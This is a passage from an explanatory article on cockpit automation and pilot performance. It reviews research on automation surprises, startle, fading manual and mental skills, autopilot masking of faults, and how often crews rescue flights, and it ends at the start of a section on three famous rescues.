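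Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach, but rare situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the pilots had to explain how they would stop the aircraft if something went wrong at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle is still pushing the thrust levers forward, and it will advance them again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Later, the observer asked how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly needed them to turn away from other traffic. Seven knew no way to do it, and another seven included at least one method that would not have worked.

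During the approach, the observer also caused a failure of the glideslope signal, which guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only cue was that some markings vanished from the main display. A few pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display.

Some of these results may overstate the danger. The pilots described the aborted take-off but did not perform it, and two thought they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have been enough. But several were unaware of the gap in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Such pilots will not ask for more training, and they will underreport the problem in surveys.

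Researchers followed the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and height far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was actually active, and they often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at the name of the new mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman conclude in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that looking at an indication does not guarantee that a person is aware of it or understands it. This is a problem for any safety assessment that assumes pilots will notice and use an indication because it is visible.

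### How often surprises happen, and how they end

These gaps matter because automation surprises are not rare. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. The pilots typically flew 28 flights a month, so that is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong height or speed, and only one of the 180 that pilots described caused any damage. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

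At that rate, 10,000 pilots would have about 30,000 surprises a year, and almost all would do no more than puzzle the crew. Defenders of the automation can fairly say that it is rarely dangerous. But Woods and Sarter argue that design deficiencies cause so little harm because pilots and airlines learn to work around them, by avoiding certain modes or warning one another about traps. If so, thousands of small recoveries make the automation look easier to use than it is.

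US incident reports contain more serious cases. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the confidential reports that airline crews sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012 and found 234 surprises. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half happened during arrival and approach, when pilots are busy and controllers give frequent instructions, and only 13% happened in cruise. Of the 213 cases with a clear trigger, 66% began with a pilot error. In about half of those, the pilots were trying to follow an air traffic control instruction.

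The two sources differ on who notices a problem. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered the surprise themselves, and none said a controller had. In the US reports, controllers were the first to notice 63% of the deviations from course. The sources probably differ because they cover different events. The Dutch pilots were recalling the last time they had wondered what the automation was doing, so almost by definition they had noticed. US crews have good reason to file a report after a controller catches a deviation, because filing can protect them from a penalty. Neither source includes surprises that nobody noticed.

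### Startle and surprise are different

Startle and surprise are different reactions, though people often use the words interchangeably. Startle is the body's response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. It begins within about a tenth of a second with a blink and tensed muscles. If the threat seems to continue, stress follows, with a faster heartbeat and quicker breathing. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what seems to be happening. A lightning strike in a forecast thunderstorm can startle a pilot without being much of a surprise. A display that quietly goes blank on a calm day is surprising but may not startle anyone.

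Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, proposed a model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. Startle causes stress, which can disturb both thinking and control of the aircraft. A surprised pilot must replace one explanation of events, or "frame", with another. A pilot who believes the aircraft is descending normally will interpret every instrument reading accordingly, and may not think of the right procedure until the frame changes. Changing it takes conscious effort, which is harder if the pilot is also stressed from being startled.

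The newest evidence supports the first half of this account better than the second. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 professional pilots each flew eight short flights in a moving simulator. The events included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a false stall warning and cargo that broke loose with a loud scrape and pitched the nose up. While flying, the pilots also heard spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. The more startled they said they had been, the more slowly they responded to the numbers. How surprised they said they had been made no significant difference.

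This does not show that surprise is harmless. The pilots were flying simple circuits in a model of a light twin-engined aircraft, and several of the events needed no action from them. Sorting odd numbers from even measures spare attention, and a pilot could keep doing it while being completely wrong about what had failed. Chen and colleagues cite mixed findings on startle. A 2024 experiment found brief mental impairment afterwards, while in a 2025 experiment startle had little effect or even improved performance on demanding tasks.

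### The same emergency without the warning

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know roughly what is coming. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether pilots' skills would carry over to events they did not expect. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes their study, in which 18 pilots faced three staples of training in a Boeing 747-400 simulator: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded promptly and much as their training prescribed when these events came in the familiar way, but their responses were slower and varied widely from one pilot to the next when the events came unexpectedly.

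Casner and his colleagues did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment designed to address this. Twenty airline pilots had a 20-minute briefing on stalls, then practised recovering from eight unusual situations, four of them stalls. They repeated the last one until they got it right. Each pilot then faced the same new stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up.

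Each pilot faced the stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise, and half had the surprise first. For the expected stall, the pilots knew it would come as they passed a landmark. For the surprise, the researchers led them to believe that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about disorientation. They then asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale mounted beside the thrust levers, and triggered the stall while he was looking down at it.

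The researchers then checked four parts of the standard recovery procedure:

- disconnecting the autothrottle first
- pushing the nose down before making large corrections with the other controls
- pushing firmly enough to end the stall warning and keep it from returning
- using the trim to help lower the nose

The pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure when the stall surprised them. Their own ratings and physical measurements confirmed that the deception mainly increased surprise and, to a lesser extent, startle.

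Some of the effect may have come from distraction, because the pilots were looking away when the surprise stall began. But real pilots are often looking at something else when a fault begins, and in other respects the test was easier than an ordinary flight. These pilots had practiced stalls earlier in the session and were waiting for the next exercise, while pilots on an ordinary flight might be hours into a quiet cruise and months past their last simulator session.

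### What several alerts do to a diagnosis

In both experiments, each emergency involved a single problem. A real fault can set off several alerts at once, because one bad sensor may feed many systems, as it did on the 737 MAX. Each alert may have its own checklist, and the crew have to decide which to follow first before they know what is wrong.

Suppose a single fault brings up five alerts, each with a checklist that takes a minute and a half, and only one of the checklists deals with the cause. A crew choosing at random will complete, on average, two other checklists first and lose three minutes. They may lose more, because following a checklist for a symptom can mean switching off something that was working, which gives them more effects to explain. Experienced pilots do much better than chance because they recognise patterns, but they cannot do this when the combination of alerts is unfamiliar.

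The alerts also take attention away from flying. According to what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle, the worse the trouble, the more a crew has to monitor, work out and tell one another. Automation that is awkward to use adds more work at the same moment. The crew may also have to think while the control column rattles or a chime repeats, with no way to turn off the noise.

How much delay this causes in practice is uncertain, and training reveals little about it. According to Flying's *Are Airlines Training Pilots for the Real World?*, airlines have long trained for one emergency at a time, while real emergencies often combine several failures. The magazine's example is Southwest Airlines flight 1380 in 2018, when an engine broke apart and debris smashed a cabin window, so the crew had to handle the engine damage and a loss of cabin pressure together.

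### Is the cause bad design, poor training or ordinary thinking?

Manufacturers have tended to blame the users. Woods and Sarter quote an industry writer who referred in 1997 to "clear misuse of automation" in the crashes of "trouble free aircraft". If that is right, the remedy is better training and stricter procedures, and the aircraft don't need to be redesigned.

Training helps with some things. In the 737-300 simulator study, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate the mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the experienced pilots had nearly as much trouble as the trainees with most of the rare situations. They had learned what they needed for ordinary flights, which seldom expose the remaining gaps in their knowledge. Sarter and Woods also found that some pilots could recite a fact about the automation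 but still fail to apply it when it mattered. Better training would have to prepare pilots to use such knowledge in unusual situations, but airlines are under pressure to shorten training.

Sarter and Woods put more weight on design, though they see the basic fault as poor coordination between pilots and automation. When most of a group of qualified pilots misunderstand the same function, it makes little sense to blame carelessness. Making some markings disappear, with no other sign, is a poor way to tell pilots about a glideslope failure. On this view, the remedy is to show clearly what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Trippe and Mauro also call for displays that show the path the automation will follow. They want changes to training and air traffic control procedures as well, because they found too many different triggers for any one remedy to address.

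A third explanation is that people who have a reasonable idea of what is going on fit new information into it until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. This usually works well, and nobody could fly an aircraft while constantly doubting everything. But it also means that even well-trained pilots with good displays will sometimes be surprised, and will take time to recognise it. If so, designers would have to give crews that time, and airlines would have to train them for situations where the evidence is ambiguous or contradictory.

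In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the Dutch survey to compare the sense-making explanation with complacency, in which pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. They reasoned that if complacency were the main cause, a surprise would sharply reduce trust. But 59% of pilots said their trust had not changed, and only 12% named excessive trust or complacency as a cause of their latest surprise. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sense-making explanation fitted better.

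De Boer and Dekker's evidence for this is rather weak. People are unlikely to describe themselves as complacent, and they may not know that they were. The most common cause in the survey, named by 63% of pilots, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker took this as a sign that pilots had misunderstood the system, because certified equipment rarely fails. That is plausible for many cases, but it means they counted the largest group of answers as support for their own view. In the US reports, the automation or another aircraft system seems to have triggered 24% of the surprises with a clear trigger, so some of the Dutch pilots were probably right about the malfunction.

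The explanations are compatible, and most surprises probably involve a bit of each. But the one an airline or manufacturer settles on affects how it judges a recovery. If it blames the surprise on a pilot's poor knowledge, a crew that copes seems to show that good pilots are safe and nothing needs to change. If it blames an opaque display or the normal limits of human thinking, the same event is a reason to expect that other good crews will meet the problem too, some of them with less time.

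### What an announced exercise leaves out

When manufacturers test an assumed crew response in a simulator, the pilots generally know that they are there to be tested. To cope with a fault in service, a crew has to do two things, which are to recognise the problem in time and then carry out the right action. An announced exercise mostly tests the second. If *q* is the chance that a crew does not recognise the problem in time, and *r* is the chance that a crew that has recognised it still gets the action wrong, then:

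**crew failure probability = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r***

Suppose *r* is 1 in 100 and *q* is 1 in 10. The full probability of crew failure is then 10.9%. But if the pilots know what is coming, *q* is close to zero, and the exercise will show a failure rate of about 1%. In the earlier fleet with 300 faults, the engineers would predict three crashes, but there would be about 33. More exercises of the same kind would measure *r* more precisely but would not correct this error.

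The formula slightly overestimates the risk if *q* includes every crew that misses the diagnosis. Some of the A330 crews before Air France 447 never identified their problem and still landed safely. So *q* should count only missed diagnoses that lead to a crash. Whether one does depends on the fault and on how close the aircraft is to the ground. For a fault that crews can survive by doing very little, announced exercises may give a fairly accurate estimate of the risk.

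A recovery in service is better evidence in this respect because the pilots were really surprised. An engineer learns something about *q* from one such recovery, but may not from a hundred recoveries in which the pilots knew the failure was coming.

Training has the same limitation as testing. *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper on the stall experiment, concluded that predictable practice may not be enough to prevent serious lapses when the real event is a surprise. A follow-up simulator study, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018), reported an advantage for training with unpredictable and varied scenarios. Since 2015, the FAA and EASA have recommended including surprise and startle in training for recovery from stalls and other loss of control.

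However, it is hard to keep an exercise surprising. To make a single stall unexpected, Landman and colleagues had to invent a second experiment, add false questions to a form and give each pilot a reason to look away. An airline could do something similar once, but its pilots would talk to one another, and the next group would expect a trick.

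## Does watching reliable automation weaken the ability to take over?

A surprise usually wears off within minutes, but how well a crew copes also depends on what its pilots did in the hours and years before it. Airline pilots spend much of that time watching automation that works. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this prepares them poorly to take over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from the cockpit.

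Her argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over if it fails. When that happens, something is probably wrong with the plant as well, so the job needs more skill than usual. But the operator has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day.

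The operator also knows less about the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Better automation weakens people's ability to take over, because it fails less often and gives them fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over.

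Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the loss of awareness and readiness in a person who watches automation instead of doing the task. Its causes include lapses in attention, which can occur within half an hour, and the fading of skills over months or years.

### How long can people watch something that works?

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies, from as early as 1950, of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event. She wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect these rare events, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working.

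Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested what happens when automation seems dependable. Forty people flew four half-hour sessions on a desktop flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

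After about 20 minutes, the people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed. The researchers called this complacency. But when watching the systems was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the routine was, so they were capable of monitoring for half an hour. They seem to have checked less when they had other work and the automation gave them no new reason to doubt it, which is a sensible way to divide attention while the automation is working.

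Airline pilots nearly always have other work. They also see far fewer failures than these participants did, and may go years without seeing a particular kind. So the experiment can't show how often a pilot would miss a failure, but there is little reason to think longer periods without trouble would make people more watchful.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and asked them about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots said they were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director on, and 7% when they flew without either aid.

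### Seeing the data without understanding it

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed that a person can pay attention and still be poorly prepared to take over. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. The help ranged from none to full automation. When the program failed, participants had to make the next decisions alone.

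Participants who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide, and their awareness depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Those using the automation still knew the basic data but understood less well what it meant for their task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that these participants had been receiving information passively instead of working with it. Similarly, a pilot who has read every altitude and speed aloud may have little idea of how the flight is developing.

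A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), compared different divisions of work between person and computer. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while the computer worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload in normal operation, but it reduced awareness and worsened performance after a failure. The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose what to do, and an airliner's flight management computer is well past that point.

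Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict what happens in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from interactions nobody can work out in advance. On this view, a designer can't add up laboratory experiments to predict how a crew will perform in a particular cockpit. Research on cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, write that some studies show a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others report workloads much like those of ordinary driving.

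The objection is a good reason not to apply laboratory percentages to airline crews, but a weaker reason to assume there is no effect. The laboratory findings broadly fit what happened at Amsterdam, where the crew missed their falling speed while the autopilot held the approach path.

### Which skills fade?

Casner and his colleagues mainly wanted to know how years of using automation had affected pilots' flying skills. Their 16 pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from the basic instruments, but only two said they still practised it at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

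The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. During the arrival, for instance, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes when flying by hand with no guidance, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. That difference was not statistically significant, though with so few pilots the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill. They controlled speed worst when they abandoned a landing and flew by hand with the autothrottle still on. They did significantly better in the same manoeuvre when they also set the thrust themselves, which suggests that mixing manual and automatic control caused some of the trouble.

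The mental skills needed for manual flight had held up less well. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument without an automatic alert. None of the 16 pilots had been practising navigation by radio beacon without the flight management computer. When they had to do it, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. An error that large probably means the pilot forgot or misunderstood the altitude, because poor handling would rarely put an airliner so far off.

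This matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept their well-learned hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. A crew facing a puzzling fault needs both kinds of skill, and usually has to diagnose the fault first.

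Pilots in the 747 study whose minds wandered more when the automation was on also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Staying involved may preserve these skills, or pilots who find the tasks easy may be more likely to stay involved. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had avoided automation, so it cannot show how much of the weakness automation caused.

The next generation may not match this relatively good hand-flying. The pilots had done about 73% of their flying in aircraft with a flight management computer, so each had flown very roughly 4,800 hours without one. Bainbridge warned that former manual operators brought skills to automated plants that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". *Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) reports that newer training courses have cut the time future airline pilots spend flying small aircraft from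 200 hours to 120.

### How an autopilot can hide a fault

Automation can also hide the signs of trouble that pilots are watching for. An autopilot keeps the aircraft steady, so if something starts to push the aircraft off course, the autopilot pushes back. The flight looks normal while the correction grows. Eventually the autopilot reaches its limit or disconnects, and the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already close to going out of control.

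Bainbridge saw that automatic control in industrial plants could "camouflage" a failure until it was beyond correction. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a gradual decline in performance, which people often regard as an advantage, makes a failure harder for the operator to see.

*Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023) describes China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine while cruising at 41,000 feet in February 1985. The crew noticed and tried to restart the engine, but left the autopilot on. As the speed fell, the autopilot kept correcting against the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The dive broke off part of the tail and tore away the landing gear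 doors.

The crew recovered and landed safely. The autopilot had worked as designed, and the NTSB blamed over-reliance on it, along with fatigue. In January 2021, a Boeing 737 flown by the Indonesian airline Sriwijaya Air was climbing out of Jakarta in a right turn when its left thrust lever began to move back by itself. The autopilot could not hold the turn against the growing imbalance in thrust, and the aircraft slowly rolled left. By the time a warning sounded, the control wheel was turned fully to the right, which apparently made the crew think they were banking too far to the right. They steered left, and the aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing all 62 people aboard.

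For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, van den Eijkel tested whether masking delays pilots. Twenty airline pilots flew a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. In one scenario, the left engine gradually lost power, and in the other, ice built up and tended to raise the nose. Each pilot faced both problems twice, once flying by hand and once on autopilot. The pilots believed the experiment was about the simulator's realism.

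After the engine failure, an aircraft flown by hand would bank 45 degrees within 22 seconds if the pilot did nothing, which is hard to overlook. With the autopilot on, the aircraft would stay under control for more than a minute while the control wheel turned steadily to the right, then enter a spin after 72 seconds. The autopilot gave an inattentive pilot about 50 more seconds to respond, but it also made the failure much easier to overlook.

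| Problem | Average time to notice, by hand | Average time to notice, on autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Engine losing power | 20.8 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Ice building up | 69.8 seconds | 77.7 seconds |

The autopilot made no real difference to how quickly pilots noticed the engine failure, because those who were not feeling the aircraft move noticed the engine gauges instead. Pilots on autopilot were slower to notice the ice, though the delay fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, eight of the 20 noticed it only once the control column had moved all the way forward and the nose had begun to rise. Of the 13 who had their hands resting on the controls, 11 noticed before that point, compared with one of the other seven. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may simply have kept them on the controls.

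The test was in some ways easy on the pilots. The simulator's column moved whenever the autopilot moved the controls, a cue that some airliners do not give. Each flight lasted about ten minutes, and three pilots recognised a problem when it came up for the second time. But automation can sometimes make a fault easier to see. One pilot said the autopilot was so steady that its growing forward push stood out as odd.

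The FAA asks designers to consider whether an autopilot could mask a condition from the crew or delay their response. For small aircraft, it advises pilots to consider not using the autopilot when they can see any ice. But van den Eijkel points out that this advice includes no examples of what may happen if pilots leave the autopilot on, and no way to check on the aircraft while it is engaged.

### Saves by an earlier generation of pilots

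Estimating the probability of crew failure from past recoveries assumes that future crews will be about as good as past ones, which won't hold if skills fade or training changes. For example, an estimate based on 30 million flights with older equipment and experienced hand-flyers may not apply to the next 30 million if the equipment is better but the crews have had less practice.

| | Older equipment and crews | Newer equipment and crews |
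|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 1 in 100,000 flights | 1 in 1,000,000 flights |
| Faults | 300 | 30 |
| Crew failure probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 25 |
| Expected crashes | 3 | 1.2 |

An analyst who combined the two periods would find about four crashes in 330 faults and estimate that crews fail 1.3% of the time, when the true rate for the next crew is 4%. Using only the newer flights might give a better estimate, but they include so few faults that she would have a 29% chance of finding no crashes.

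Her mistake would matter most if the newer aircraft had an unforeseen design weakness. If that weakness caused a fault as often as the old equipment had, the newer crews would have 12 crashes in 30 million flights, compared with three for the older crews. These numbers are invented, and the real difference between the crews could be much smaller. Crews could also get better. After the Amsterdam crash, Boeing's letter to airlines probably helped the next four 737 crews react within seconds, so judging those crews by earlier recoveries would have underestimated them.

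The record also misses some faults because the autopilot masks them. If it compensates for a developing fault until the aircraft lands, the crew may have nothing to report, and the event will not appear as a recovery or as a fault.

### If pilots are losing skills, why is flying so safe?

Accidents have become rarer while automation has spread. Mohrmann cites airline industry figures of 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2019, 60% lower than in 2001. This decline is the best evidence against the worry that reliable automation leaves pilots dangerously unprepared. If it did, one might expect the rate to have risen.

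But an accident rate depends on both how often faults occur and how often crews fail to handle them. In the invented example, the crash rate falls by 60% even though crews become four times as likely to fail, because the fault becomes ten times rarer. The real accident rate could therefore have fallen whether pilots got worse at taking over, stayed the same or got better. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to give comparable crews the same unexpected fault in a simulator every few years and compare the results.

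The accident rate is a much stronger argument against giving up automation. Even in the example, passengers are safer in the newer fleet. Automation has probably saved many lives even though it weakens pilots' skills, and the practical question is how to reduce that skill loss.

Mohrmann thinks the improvement is levelling off, partly because of what he calls brittleness, meaning that crews perform very well in situations that procedures cover but can fail badly outside them. He suspects that long experience with reliable systems and training that emphasises following procedures have eroded pilots' ability to adapt more than the industry assumes. He illustrates this with seven accidents from the past two decades. Accidents are a poor sample because they leave out the crews who adapted, but his explanation fits the mental skills that had weakened in the 747 pilots.

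### Would more hand-flying help?

At the 2012 forum that Rosenkrans reported, one audience member complained that the industry expects pilots to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft with their manual skills, yet normally requires them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. David Woods, who has studied automation surprises, said that in the mid-1990s researchers had recommended more practice with unusual situations, and that "we still have not taken this seriously". In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

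The 747 experiment offers only limited support for the idea that practising hand-flying helps. Pilots who said they had recently practised it did not perform significantly better on the arrival or the approach than those who had not, though sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a benefit. Still, a policy of switching off the autopilot on clear days would mostly exercise hand-flying, the skill that had lasted best. To maintain the others, pilots would also have to navigate without the computer now and then, or work out where the descent should begin before looking at the computer's answer. Mike Carriker of Boeing proposed something similar at the forum. He wanted pilots to fly by hand what they had just watched the automatic system do, so that they would recognise the situation if the system ever dropped out.

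Training in recovery from stalls and other upsets prepares pilots for the moment after the automation disengages. US airlines have had to provide it since March 2019, so the rule can have contributed little to the fall in accidents up to that year. Better evidence comes from simulator studies by Landman and her colleagues, in which varied, unpredictable practice gave pilots some advantage.

Bainbridge had already recognized that such practice is limited, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She wanted training to teach general strategies, using rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions did not cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her point to the whole discipline. It argues that specialists tend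 to treat variation in how people work as a problem to control, although few of their own procedures, training schemes or automated systems would work without that variation.

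## How often do pilots rescue flights, and what does that record show?

Some safety researchers think the usual evidence is biased against pilots. Investigators may spend a year or more on a flight that crashes, but almost nobody studies flights where the crew caught a problem early and dealt with it. If there are enough such flights, people are a large part of what keeps flying safe, and anyone who treats a recovery only as a warning about the design misses much of its value.

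### Safety-II and the case for studying what goes right

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, calls the usual approach Safety-I. It defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, and it treats people mainly as a source of error. He proposes adding Safety-II, which defines safety as having as many things as possible go right and studies how people make that happen. Writing for NASA, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) explained his argument and tried to apply it to airlines in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*.

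Part of the argument is that accidents are a tiny and unusual sample of what crews do, since the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight is about 1 in 5 million. In a year without accidents, a Safety-I analyst would have nothing to measure.

Hollnagel also argues that written procedures never fit every situation, and that work goes well because people keep adjusting what they do. An airline that studies only the adjustments that ended badly may forbid something its pilots rely on every day. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, only 12.4% of which fully followed the published arrival path. Some of the other crews were presumably avoiding storms, but the data don't show how many had a good reason.

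The NASA team interviewed pilots and tower controllers and searched flight recordings for examples of useful adjustments. In one recording, a crew reset the selected speed in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet, which nobody would file a report about. The interviewees considered such actions part of the job, which is one reason there is hardly any data on them. In a later talk, *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, Holbrook (2021) noted that human actions can reduce safety as well as promote it.

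James Reason, a psychologist who spent most of his career studying human error, made a related argument in *The Human Contribution* (2008), which treats people as heroes as well as hazards. He thought temperament mattered along with skill, and wrote of "realistic optimism" in people who kept trying when a system had broken down. One example is the crew of a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines in volcanic ash in 1982. They repeated the restart procedure while they considered ditching in the Indian Ocean, and eventually regained enough power to land.

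During the Second World War, the Allies wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Holbrook and colleagues at NASA use this example to argue for collecting the evidence that the aviation industry ignores. But records of pilot recoveries have the same gap, because they show which faults crews can survive and leave out the faults they cannot.

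The Safety-II argument is most persuasive when someone proposes replacing the pilots. Holbrook and colleagues call any prediction of an autonomous aircraft's safety "incomplete and inherently suspect" if it ignores what people contribute now. This is hard to dispute, but to know what would be lost without pilots, we need to know how often they rescue a flight.

### How often do crews deal with a malfunction?

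The best-known figure, that crews handle a malfunction on one flight in five, comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group, which included the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, took the figure from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA). In these audits, trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the difficulties the crew meet, the errors they make and how they deal with both. The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a "threat" on 20% of the 9,155 flights they had covered worldwide.

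A threat is anything that can complicate a flight and may reduce its safety margins. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of flights. A crew that takes off with one of its two air-conditioning units out of order, and flies lower as a result, has managed a threat but hasn't rescued the flight. The working group listed the kinds of malfunction behind the accidents and incidents it studied, but not the kinds that occurred on the LOSA flights, so its figures don't show how many of those malfunctions were serious.

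Most of these malfunctions were probably minor. If a flight lasts three hours on average, a malfunction on every fifth flight is about one per 15 flight hours. Certification rules allow a single minor failure condition about once in 1,000 hours, so 67 such conditions at that limit would account for the whole figure, and an airliner has many parts that can fail in a minor way. The 20% is therefore consistent with aircraft working as their engineers predicted. Holbrook and colleagues describe the malfunctions more strongly, as "requiring flight crew intervention", which makes the figure sound more like a count of rescues than it is.

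The working group also read the official reports on 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents", which investigators had examined although they fell short of an accident. Malfunctions played a part in over half of the incidents but only 15% of the accidents, or about four. A malfunction that the crew handles well is counted as an incident rather than an accident, so these percentages can't give a success rate or show that crews cope with malfunctions and crash for other reasons. The working group also warned that the figures don't represent all accidents or incidents.

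A good record can mislead, as another LOSA figure shows. An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high close to the ground, and airlines generally tell crews to abandon it and go around. On the observed flights, crews went around from only 3% of these approaches. They landed safely from the other 97%, with 87% of the total staying within all normal limits and 10% exceeding some limit, such as by touching down slightly long. Of the crews that went around, 98% exceeded some limit while doing so. A crew that lands well from an unstabilised approach has recovered from its own mistake, but it has also practised a habit that contributed to the Amsterdam crash, even though the results make continuing look like the better choice.

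Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) looked for rescues more directly in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA. They analysed 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented a worse outcome, taken mainly from an FAA collection of lessons learned and a pilots' union's airmanship awards. Such a sample can show how crews save flights, but not how often.

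The researchers also deliberately left out the crews' mistakes, some of which were large. Two flights show how the same event can be counted as either a rescue or a pilot error. In 2001 the pilots of Air Transat flight 236 glided an A330 about 75 miles to the Azores with both engines dead. Earlier, they had responded to a fuel imbalance by sending fuel to the leaking side, where it drained away. In 2007 the crew of American Airlines flight 1400 landed safely with an engine fire, but the NTSB found that they had prolonged the fire by interrupting the emergency checklist.

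| Figure | How researchers got it | What counts as a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions on 20% of flights | Observers in the cockpit on 9,155 flights | The crew dealt with a malfunction, however minor |
| Malfunctions in over half of 20 major incidents | A working group classified official reports | The malfunction did not end in an accident |
| 14 accidents with a better outcome than expected | Researchers chose well-documented cases | The crew prevented something worse, even if people died |
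| About one automation surprise per 100 flights | Dutch pilots estimated their own | The pilots noticed, and nearly always nothing came of it |

If one flight in five has a malfunction and one in 5 million has a fatal accident, there are about a million flights with a malfunction for every fatal accident of any kind. None of these sources estimates how many of those million flights would have crashed without a pilot, and the number could be anywhere from a handful to thousands.

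### What three famous rescues owed to skill, design and luck

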